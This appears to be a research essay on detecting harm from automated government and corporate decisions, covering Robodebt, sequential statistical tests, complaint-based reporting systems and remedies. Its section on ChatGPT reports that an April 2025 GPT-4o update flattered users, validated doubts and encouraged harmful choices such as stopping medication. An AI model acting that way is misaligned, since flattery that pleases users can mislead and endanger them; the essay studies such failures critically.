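A much worse system would take far fewer reviews to detect. Nearly every averaged debt failed the 2014 test of Robodebt's method, so five or six reviews would usually have been enough.

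The test depends on the reviewers being right, though. If they misunderstand the law, as Australian officials did with the automatic cancellations, they will approve unlawful decisions. If they misjudge one case in ten, as in the Medicare example, they will usually raise a false alarm about a system with a normal error rate.

### Heart surgery and Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered more than 200 of his patients, most of them elderly, between 1975 and 1998. Each death looked like that of an old person who had been ill, and investigators caught him because of a badly forged will. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a version of Wald's test to records of his patients aged 65 and over, and to the deaths of babies who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995, which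 were the subject of a public inquiry. The test is risk-adjusted, meaning it compares the number of deaths with the number expected for patients of that kind.

The test could have raised an alarm about Bristol once the 1991 national register of heart surgery had come out. It might have exposed Shipman in 1985, 13 years before the murders ended, or only in 1997, one year before, depending on the source of the data and the doctors he was compared with. The researchers also tested a group of London heart surgeons and found no significant departure from the expected results.

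The method seems easier than it is when the murderer is already known. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a pilot study in which many family doctors had apparently high death rates for blameless reasons, such as looking after old people in care homes. *Commissioned Analysis of Surgical Performance Using Routine Data* (Spiegelhalter, Aylin and colleagues) reports that the sources of the Bristol data were inconsistent with each other and of "mediocre quality".

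*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a trial that applied a sequential test to data from 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. The test flagged six cases of unusually high yearly mortality, at three hospitals. The state's own public reports had identified a similar number, five, at two hospitals.

England has used such tests on live data since 2007, through a system at Imperial College London that grew out of work for the Bristol inquiry. Every month the system checks deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals), which makes more than 16,000 separate series. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues calculated in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (2018) that chance alone could have produced 49 of the 255 alerts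 between 2011 and 2013, or 19 per cent, even with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 per series per year.

Deaths fell after the alerts, but the alerts may not have caused the fall. In the three months up to an alert, hospitals had on average 1.9 times the expected number of deaths in the group concerned. In the next three months the ratio was 1.3, although letters typically reached hospitals only at the end of that period. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. Alerts are also triggered when a figure is at its highest, and a figure that is high partly by chance tends to fall without any intervention, as Cecil and colleagues acknowledge.

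### Comparing who reports with who uses the system

Nobody records every wrong benefit decision or refused loan the way hospitals record every death, and reviewing decisions at random costs money. Complaints are cheaper to collect, but counting them is no better than counting appeals for estimating the error rate.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a sequential test that uses complaints as its only evidence of harm. It can identify a group that submits far more than its share of the reports, but it can't measure the overall rate of harm. Whoever runs the test needs to know the make-up of everyone who uses the system, such as all applicants for a loan. They divide these people into groups, which may overlap, by age, sex, race or anything else the reports record.

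Let *p* be a group's share of all users and *m* its long-run share of reports. Whoever runs the test chooses a factor β and tries to reject the null hypothesis that *m* is at most β*p*. If a group makes up 10 per cent of users and β is 1.5, the null hypothesis is that the group sends at most 15 per cent of reports. The test runs separately for each group and updates with every report.

Dai and colleagues offer two procedures. The first counts the reports from each group and raises an alarm when the count after *t* reports reaches

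*t*β*p* + *C*√(2.07 *t* ln(*k*(2 + log₂ *t*)²/α)),

where *k* is the number of groups and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. The first term is the most that the null hypothesis would lead one to expect, and the second is a margin for chance and repeated checking. Suppose there are 20 groups, α is 10 per cent and *C* is ½. After 400 reports, the limit for the group in the example is 60 plus a margin of 46, so 106 reports would raise an alarm. That is more than a quarter of the total, from a tenth of the users. After 4,000 reports the limit is 748, or 19 per cent, because chance matters less in larger numbers. A smaller value of *C*, based on the group's size, would lower the first limit to 93 reports, but the error guarantee is then only approximate until many reports have come in.

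The second procedure works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each report, bets that it will come from the group. At the largest stake the procedure allows, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.85 and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the group sends exactly 15 per cent of reports, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1. The gambler can therefore expect to profit only if the null hypothesis is false. The procedure starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each report according to how earlier bets would have turned out.

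The alarm goes off when the gambler's money reaches *k*/α, which is $200 in the example. By Ville's inequality, someone playing a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever multiplying their money by 200. Across 20 groups, the chance of wrongly flagging any of them is therefore at most 20/200, or 10 per cent, however long the test runs. The counting procedure has the same guarantee when *C* is ½. If a group's true share of reports exceeds its limit, both procedures will eventually raise an alarm.

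### From reports to harm

The guarantee covers who sends the reports, not who suffers the harm. To get from one to the other, the test needs an assumption about how readily people report:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative readiness to report.

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Readiness is the group's number of reports per harmed person divided by the average number. Suppose a test flags a group at a β of 1.75, and no group is more than 1.25 times as ready to report as the average. The group's relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40 per cent more often than the average user. If the group might be twice as ready to report, the same result would be consistent with no extra harm.

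Nobody can learn from the reports alone how readily people file them. Dai and colleagues also assume that reports are independent of one another and come from a stable mix of people, though they explain that the test can work under looser conditions.

### Vaccines and mortgages

The first experiment used the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US database of health problems after vaccination. Patients can report problems voluntarily, while manufacturers and health professionals must report some of them. Researchers now know that covid vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. Dai and colleagues replayed the myocarditis reports from 2021 in the order they arrived. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, and set the chance of a false alarm at 10 per cent.

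With β at 2, the betting procedure flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The counting procedure with the full guarantee took 69 and 530 reports for the same groups, respectively. Even with β at 3, the betting procedure flagged the young men after only 80 reports. Published analyses later confirmed that they were the worst-affected group.

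However, the reports happened to arrive in an order that favored early detection. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the betting procedure flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles, and the counting procedure did so in only about 20. The researchers also knew to look for myocarditis. Doctors' accounts of individual patients might have pointed an administrator to it in early 2021, but searching for every possible side effect would have required stricter limits and more reports.

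The mortgage experiment was harder. Martinez and Kirchner found in 2021 that American lenders refused applicants of some races more often than applicants of other races with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used 2019 data on about 183,000 people whom three large lenders had refused, and sorted applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them in three ways and averaged the results over 100 random orderings of the reports. The table shows how many reports the betting procedure needed before its first alarm.

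| β | Healthy applicants likeliest to report | Everyone refused reports | Healthy applicants least likely to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The groups flagged first had suffered harmful refusals at 1.65 to 1.98 times the average rate, so the procedure mostly worked as intended. But it raised alarms soonest when the people with the weakest complaints were the most likely to report. Reporting habits then differed more between groups, which made some groups stand out for reasons other than harm. In one such simulation, the approximate version of the counting procedure stopped after only 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

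The table also shows that raising β from 1.2 to 1.8, which protects against groups that report more readily, requires 11 to 26 times as many reports. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and raising it as reports come in, which the mathematics allows.

Their measure of harm is the share of all applicants in a group who have healthy finances and are refused, so it depends partly on what share of the group has healthy finances. Suppose a lender refuses 5 per cent of financially healthy applicants in every group. The harmful refusal rate will be 3 per cent in a group where 60 per cent of applicants are financially healthy, and 2 per cent in a group where 40 per cent are. The first rate is 1.5 times the second, even though the lender treated financially healthy applicants in both groups alike. An alarm of this kind is a good reason to examine the lender's files, but it doesn't prove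 discrimination.

### A standing system for reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes permanent reporting systems for AI products. People affected by one product report their bad experiences, someone combines the reports as they arrive, and certain results lead to action. The company that makes the product, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run the reporting system. This differs from the AI Incident Database, which collects news about many AI systems and so receives few reports about any one of them.

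The main model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). A single illness after a vaccination may be a coincidence, so its administrators look mainly at whether reports of that illness are unusually frequent for that vaccine. They usually compare the reports with a historical rate, and regulators already use sequential tests to monitor vaccines and medical devices. An alarm leads to further research or a warning to doctors and the public. This process has uncovered several side effects that mattered to patients.

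The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint in its database to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from analysing them together. The consumer may get an answer, but the bank's other customers may never benefit from it. Equifax similarly handled each disputed debt separately.

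Their main AI example is a change in ChatGPT's personality. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users posted examples online, including answers that encouraged people to stop taking medication. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

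Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. It had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the flattery worse. So OpenAI was already pooling feedback from a great many people, but that feedback measured what they enjoyed, and a person whom a chatbot has talked into a bad decision may well give it a thumbs-up.

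Dai and colleagues credit the public complaints with OpenAI's quick reversal. Likes and reposts on Twitter roughly tallied the reports, and the fault was easy to show in a funny or shocking screenshot. OpenAI's explanation lists user feedback among several signals, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the posts mattered. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions after weeks of talking to ChatGPT. National magazines covered these stories, but Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI. The problem was harder to fix, and they suspect that a series of individual stories also put less pressure on the company than many similar complaints at once.

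### Where pooled reports fail

A reporting system misses people who don't know they were harmed. Borrowers whose credit scores were wrong in 2022 had no reason to report anything. If one group is harmed at twice the average rate but its members are half as likely to recognise the harm, the group's share of reports will match its share of the population, and collecting more reports won't reveal the pattern. Only a check that doesn't depend on complaints, such as a review of randomly chosen cases, would find it.

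Harm to a small group is hard to detect even when everyone reports it. Families in Northern Ireland were about 3.5 per cent of those whose child benefit HM Revenue & Customs investigated, but about 5.2 per cent of those confirmed as eligible. Suppose every wrongly suspended family had been equally likely to report, and someone had compared the four nations of the UK with β at 1.2 and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. Even with perfectly chosen bets, the betting procedure would have needed about 3,000 reports on average. Journalists needed only a few, because the families all described flying home through Dublin. Someone should therefore read the reports as well as count them. Dai and colleagues discuss software that can sort large numbers of written complaints by subject.

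An organised campaign of false reports can also create a pattern. In the earlier example, a group that made up 10 per cent of users needed 106 of the first 400 reports to set off the counting alarm. If the group had sent 40, in proportion to its size, about 85 false reports would be enough to set it off. The statistical guarantee offers no protection here because it holds only when reports arrive independently. A company could also hide a real problem by arranging for many reports from other groups. Whoever runs the reporting system could make such manipulation harder by accepting one report per decision, requiring a case number, and checking a random sample of reports against the files. But each requirement would also discourage some real victims from reporting.

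The test by Dai and colleagues would miss harm that falls evenly on everyone, since no group would send more than its share of reports. The ChatGPT update seems to have caused this kind of harm. Grouping people differently can sometimes help reveal a pattern. Robodebt's false debts might have looked evenly spread by age or sex, but people with irregular earnings would have stood out if the reports had recorded how people were paid. Otherwise someone has to compare the total number of reports with the usual number, as VAERS does, or review a random sample with Wald's test.

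None of these methods obliges anyone to respond to an alarm. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users in 2020 and 2021 and found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of the videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. A company that runs its own reporting system can keep the results secret, and an outside group may run out of money. But drivers and their supporters used FairFare, a project that pooled data on ride-hailing pay, to help win new legislation.

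The English hospital alerts went to a regulator that could investigate, but that didn't guarantee a quick response. Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the Midlands, set off alarms for several kinds of treatment from mid-2007. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, the trust repeatedly blamed the alarms on how it had coded its records. This was plausible because coding causes many false alarms. The regulator followed up only 42 of the 85 alerts it handled in the year from August 2007. It began a full investigation of the trust in March 2008 and found sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients.

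## What the cases share, where they differ and what would have caught them earlier

The table orders the cases by detection lag, with the two that are still running at the end.

| Case | Harm per person | Total harm | First signal | Who held it | Stopping decision | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam grades | Usually one grade | About 280,000 lowered grades, some of them correct | Gap between the formula's and the teachers' grades, before results day in August 2020 | Ofqual | Ofqual and the government, 17 August 2020 | 4 days from publication |
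| Equifax scores | Mostly small, though one borrower alleged $150 a month | Over 600,000 scores at least 10 points too low | Internal investigation, 22 March 2022 | Equifax | Equifax, 8 April 2022 | 17 days |
| Australian payment cancellations | A$1,430 to A$1,670 | About A$1.5 million, 964 people | Lawyers' warning, September 2023 | Employment department | Its secretary, July 2024 | Almost 10 months |
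| UK child benefit | About £260 for two children over six weeks, at 2025–26 rates | About 14,400 families confirmed as eligible by July 2026 | Pilot results, December 2024 | HMRC | HMRC, end of October 2025 | At least 10 months |
| Michigan fraud findings | Demands often above $10,000 | About 44,000 wrong findings | Jump in cases, late 2013 | Lawyers for the unemployed | Agency director, about August 2015 | Just under 2 years |
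| Robodebt | About A$2,000 taken | A$751 million, 381,000 people | Failed test and legal advice, on file at launch in July 2015 | Two departments | Minister, November 2019 | 4 years 4 months |
| TransUnion terrorist alerts | A refused sale or loan | At least 1,853 people's reports sent out in seven months | Lawsuit, 2005 | TransUnion | None by February 2011 | More than 5 years |
| Dutch childcare benefit | About €30,000 a year in some families | Roughly 40,000 recognised parents, a disputed count | Officials' written warnings, by the end of 2012 | Tax office | Ministers and the highest administrative court, October 2019 | Nearly 7 years |
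| Australian aged-care tool | Too little care, or a long wait | Unknown | Complaints and review requests, by April 2026 | Health department | None by early December 2026 | At least 8 months |
| Medicare Advantage denials | From a week's delay to lost care | Unknown | Audits, 2015 | Medicare's regulator | None | 11 years so far |

Many of these figures can't be compared directly. The Robodebt total is money the government took, while the Michigan amounts are what the agency demanded. The Australian government demanded A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, more than twice what it took, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, puts the number of victims at 526,000. The court's figure includes people who received a demand and never paid, so the two counts presumably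 define a false debt differently.

Measuring harm in money also misses some of the worst of it. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 after they fell behind, and whose two young daughters went into care. It reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number at over 1,600. Neither figure measures how many of the removals the debts caused.

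Each lag starts at the first signal, and those signals varied greatly in strength. Lawyers in Michigan had noticed a jump in cases, while Australian officials had a legal opinion and a failed test. The lags also leave out any time before the first signal, which was another 17 months for the payment cancellations.

### Why the harm continued

In six of the ten cases, someone had evidence before the launch or within months of it, which counts against the explanation that these harms lasted because nobody could see them. Robodebt is the strongest counterexample, since the government had the evidence in its files before it issued the first false debt.

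The best evidence for missing signals is an error that isn't in the table. Carney reports that from 2004 to 2020, Australia's welfare agency used the wrong method to divide earnings when a worker's pay fortnight straddled two benefit fortnights. The mistakes were small and could go in either direction, and they went unnoticed for 16 years, longer than any lag above. The table can include only harms that somebody eventually found, so it probably understates how much missing signals matter.

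The idea that harms go undetected because knowledge of them is scattered fits Medicare Advantage best. Each patient knew of one denial and regulators saw one overall rate, so neither could see that one insurer's denials of nursing care had risen ninefold until Senate staff asked for separate figures. The Dutch case is the strongest evidence against this explanation. The parents at De Appelbloesem were already a recognisable group, and parliament was considering a motion about them in 2010–11, yet the rule remained in place until 2019.

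Robodebt is the clearest case of officials who knew and kept quiet, although even a judge with a large case file could mistake this for incompetence. Justice Murphy approved the first settlement in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) and found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. In 2026 Justice Beach wrote that the people who devised the scheme had "acted in contumelious disregard of individual rights". The government settled before trial, so no court has ruled on the claim that officials knowingly or recklessly abused their powers.

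Equifax is the main counterexample, because it found its fault within five days and fixed it within another 17. Organisations tolerate errors they know about only when continuing is easier or more profitable than stopping, and Equifax gained nothing from a broken server.

The remaining possible explanation is that continuing did the organizations no harm. TransUnion is the strongest evidence for this, because it went on matching customers to terrorists by name alone even after losing to Sandra Cortez. The payment cancellations are the strongest evidence against it. They saved the Australian government only about A$1.5 million, a trivial sum for a federal department, yet pausing them still took almost ten months. Caution and slow legal work are enough to explain that delay.

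In the Robodebt and Dutch cases, officials had the evidence and also had savings targets to meet. Together, these explain the lags of four and seven years better than either does alone.

### Was automation to blame?

Several scholars think automation gets too much of the blame for Robodebt. The University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021) quotes Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy, who considered Robodebt an intentional policy and not a design mistake. It also quotes the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel, who wrote that the technology worked very effectively but "was asked to do something daft". An essay from the Australian Academy of the Humanities blames decisions meant to make debts as hard as possible to dispute. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) discusses the work of Paul Henman, who titled his article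 "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure" and pointed to a public service too eager to please ministers.

There is good evidence for blaming the rules more than the computers. The Australian department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten of its clients had steady incomes, so anyone could have seen that averaging would fail, with or without a computer. The Dutch case supports this view even more strongly, because officials judged the parents' evidence and a strict reading of the law turned a small shortfall into a debt for the whole year.

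Automation can make a bad idea affect more people, faster. Robodebt raised 794,000 debts in 52 months, or about 15,000 a month. When officers still checked each case by hand, a bad idea could affect only as many people as they had time to check.

Automation also shifted the burden of proof onto the person accused. Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes automation as using data to create "digital defaults" for decisions, the results that follow if nobody steps in. When the default is a debt, failing to reply counts against the person. About 60 per cent of people in the Robodebt trial never replied, and in Michigan a missing reply was enough for a finding of fraud. Pursuit's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* points out that people needed payslips for the period in question to fight a Robodebt. Carney notes that at one stage the department deliberately left its phone number and email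 address off the notices.

Michigan offers something close to a test of whether human involvement reduces errors, because the same law and penalties applied whether or not an investigator took part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reversed 85 per cent of the findings made by computer alone and 44 per cent of those that an investigator had also handled. If the lower rate had applied to all 40,195 computer-only findings, about 16,500 fewer would have been reversed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the true effect of involving an investigator could be smaller. An error rate of 44 per cent with an investigator involved is still terrible, which weakens the argument that human involvement is an adequate safeguard.

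The critics are right about where most of the errors came from, but governments need more than better policies. Bad policies will keep appearing, and a system that treats silence as agreement will apply the next one to everybody before many people have understood the letter they were sent.

### Looking for harm that nobody has reported

Random review would probably have shortened the Michigan case most. If 85 per cent of the computer-only findings were wrong, and the agency had rechecked ten of them at random in the first month, there was about a 99 per cent chance that more than half of the ten would turn out wrong. A proper sample of 400 files, at two hours each, would take one employee about half a year, which is a small amount of work for a programme of this size. False alarms would come mainly from careless reviewers, who will find errors even in a sound system.

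The same review would have failed for the payment cancellations, because the agencies' own checkers misread the law the same way the programmers did. A review can also find errors without changing anything. In a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials, the inspector general found that 13 per cent were for care that met the coverage rules, but the denials continued.

An independent audit is well suited to catching errors that insiders share, and one could have prevented the unlawful payment cancellations from the start. Carney reports another fault of this type in the same system, which a careful reader could find without statistics. The law gave people 28 days to reconnect with their employment service after they first received notice, but the computer counted from the missed contact, which put an estimated 310,000 people at risk of having their payments cancelled.

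Audits help less when the harm is lawful, as it seems to be with the aged-care tool. They also fail if the audited agency controls the result. The Royal Commission found that the head of Human Services had told consultants not to deliver a critical report on Robodebt.

Their main drawback is delay. In May 2025, according to the National Audit Office, operational staff at HMRC held a workshop and decided to drop the employment check that had protected many eligible families in the pilot. No senior official had to approve the change, and HMRC had no duty to tell the cross-government board that approved its use of the travel data. An audit whenever a process changes between pilot and launch would probably have caught this, but added some weeks' delay. The board has since introduced an annual check, which seems too infrequent because the rollout went wrong in under three months.

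Australia still has no general auditor of automated decisions. Kate Chaney, an MP, complained in April that nothing had come of the recommended law on automation either (*Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, 2026). In June, Parliament was debating a bill that would let computers make even discretionary decisions about disability support, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2026).

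### Getting a response

Publishing tribunal decisions would have done the most to expose Robodebt earlier. The government appealed none of the 220 first-tier rulings that the debts were invalid (University of Sydney, 2023). If the tribunal had published Terry Carney's ruling in March 2017, the test cases of 2019 might have come two years earlier.

Publishing rulings takes little work beyond removing names, though somebody has to pick out the important ones from thousands a year. Publication can do harm where courts side with the agency, as it did when Dutch ministers read a series of published rulings as proof that the law left them no choice. Publication also doesn't help borrowers and students who have no tribunal to go to.

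A duty to answer alarms would require a named official to respond to credible evidence of harm by a set deadline, and to send that response in writing to someone outside the agency. It might have brought Dutch parents relief up to two and a half years sooner. In a March 2017 memo, Sandra Palmen told managers that they had treated families wrongly, but the managers never discussed the memo's substance. Under a 30-day deadline, they would have had to accept her advice or explain to an outsider why it was mistaken.

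Robodebt shows how such a duty can fail. Officials answered the Ombudsman but misled him, so the duty would need to cover the underlying documents as well as the reply. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a system to bring significant tribunal rulings to the attention of the head of Social Services. That would at least have made it harder to claim ignorance of them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission believes that the reforms to budget proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman should be enough to prevent similar corruption. This may be optimistic, because most of what went wrong with Robodebt didn't meet the definition of corruption.

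The drawback is that staff spend time on false alarms, which may have made up a fifth of the English hospital alerts. If every alarm needs a full legal opinion, officials will soon write the same reply to all of them.

### Making it costly to continue

An automatic pause stops new decisions once a warning figure passes a set limit, and someone has to justify starting again. Suppose HMRC had used one for child benefit, with a limit of 12 calls from families per 100 open cases. Its weekly figures show that the rate reached 13 in the week of 29 September 2025, so the pause would have begun on 6 October. HMRC suspended payments to roughly 14,000 more families after that date, and more than 8,000 of them were probably eligible.

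A limit of nine would have stopped the scheme in mid-August, when the rate briefly rose to ten on only 85 calls. Managers would surely have called that a false alarm. But if the early cases resembled the later ones, about six in ten of those families were eligible, so the alarm would have been correct.

Pausing can be expensive. HMRC estimates gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the year. When it restarted in March 2026, it opened only 50 cases a week, then 100. At 100 a week, it would need more than four years to open as many cases as it did in autumn 2025, but it plans to speed up and expects its five-year savings to be broadly unchanged.

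Pauses work best for systems that take something away. Stopping the aged-care tool without a replacement would leave older people waiting longer for help, and England could hardly have issued no grades. An outsider also needs to decide when a pause ends. Human Services partly paused Robodebt in 2017 and resumed it after an Ombudsman's report. The department's own officials had given evidence that distorted that report.

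Collective claims make it more expensive to continue a harmful practice. TransUnion could absorb one customer's award, but a claim brought in 2005 on behalf of everyone it had mislabelled might have persuaded it to compare birth dates years before Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car. The Supreme Court's later ruling, however, would have excluded people whose reports never reached a lender.

These cases cost little per person when they are simple. The first Robodebt settlement compensated about 394,000 people, with reasonable legal costs of A$8.4 million, or A$21 each. But someone still has to take the financial risk. Justice Murphy doubted that any litigation funder would have backed the case, and thought it probably would not have gone ahead unless the victims' law firm had agreed to be paid only if it won. The second settlement is more individualised and costs far more to run, allowing up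 to A$60 million for administration and A$35 million for a funder. Spread over the 125,000 claimants reported by The New Daily, that is A$760 each, while the fixed payments are A$1,000 or A$1,750.

Lawsuits are also slow, and for Medicare Advantage they have been too slow to stop anything. In August 2026, nearly three years after families sued UnitedHealth, the parties had yet to argue whether the case could be a class action, according to a filing in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026). The Robodebt class action began only on the day the government announced the end of averaging.

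### When a learned model replaces a written rule

Robodebt was wrong about casual workers for the same reason each time, so anyone who understood one case could understand them all. Suppose the department had instead trained a model to estimate fortnightly earnings from a person's occupation, age, employer and address. It might be right about most casual workers but wrong about a hairdresser whose salon closes every January and, for an unrelated reason, about a driver who changed jobs in May. A tribunal that corrected the hairdresser's debt would learn nothing about the driver's, and the agency could truthfully reply that the model is accurate on average.

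A single test case can still succeed if it challenges the method. Carney objected that an average doesn't prove what a person earned in a given fortnight, and that objection would also apply to a learned estimate, however sophisticated the model. The difference matters more where the law requires a judgment, such as how long a patient needs nursing care. Challenging each denial may then require separate medical evidence, and insurers can argue that the patients have too little in common to sue together.

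Random review still measures the overall error rate, because its margin of error doesn't depend on how the system works. But a low overall rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 per cent of cases for one tenth of the population and 3.3 per cent for everyone else, which is 5 per cent overall. A sample of 400 would contain about 40 people from that tenth, with about eight errors among them. The estimate for the group would then be 20 per cent, give or take 12 points. To get within five points, reviewers would need about 250 files from that group alone, or 2,500 in total for the same precision in ten groups. They would also have to guess which groups to look at.

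Developers may also retrain a model, so a ruling on last year's version is weak evidence about this year's. Auditors therefore need the old versions and the data that went into each decision. They can then run the same file again with one fact changed and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with a human official.

Compensation also becomes harder when a model's errors have no common feature, because someone has to decide each case afresh. Australia could search for every debt based on averaging and cancel them together. Deciding case by case has proved hard in the Netherlands, even without a learned model at the centre of the scandal. NL Times (2026) reports that officials believed parents who said they had never received a letter from the tax office, because they assumed its records of letters were incomplete. The ministry now says it can't tell how many parents it wrongly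 compensated without reassessing every file.

Recent systems provide limited evidence about learned models. HMRC's travel check and the Australian aged-care tool, both launched in 2025, use written rules. The WISeR test in traditional Medicare does use AI, and hospitals have reported longer waits, but those don't show how many refusals were wrong. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 is more informative. Its flattery took a different form in each conversation, yet users recognised it within days, and OpenAI began restoring the old version four days after the release. OpenAI could do this without working out which answers had hurt anyone, whereas a benefits agency that withdrew a faulty model would still have to find everyone it had wrongly billed.
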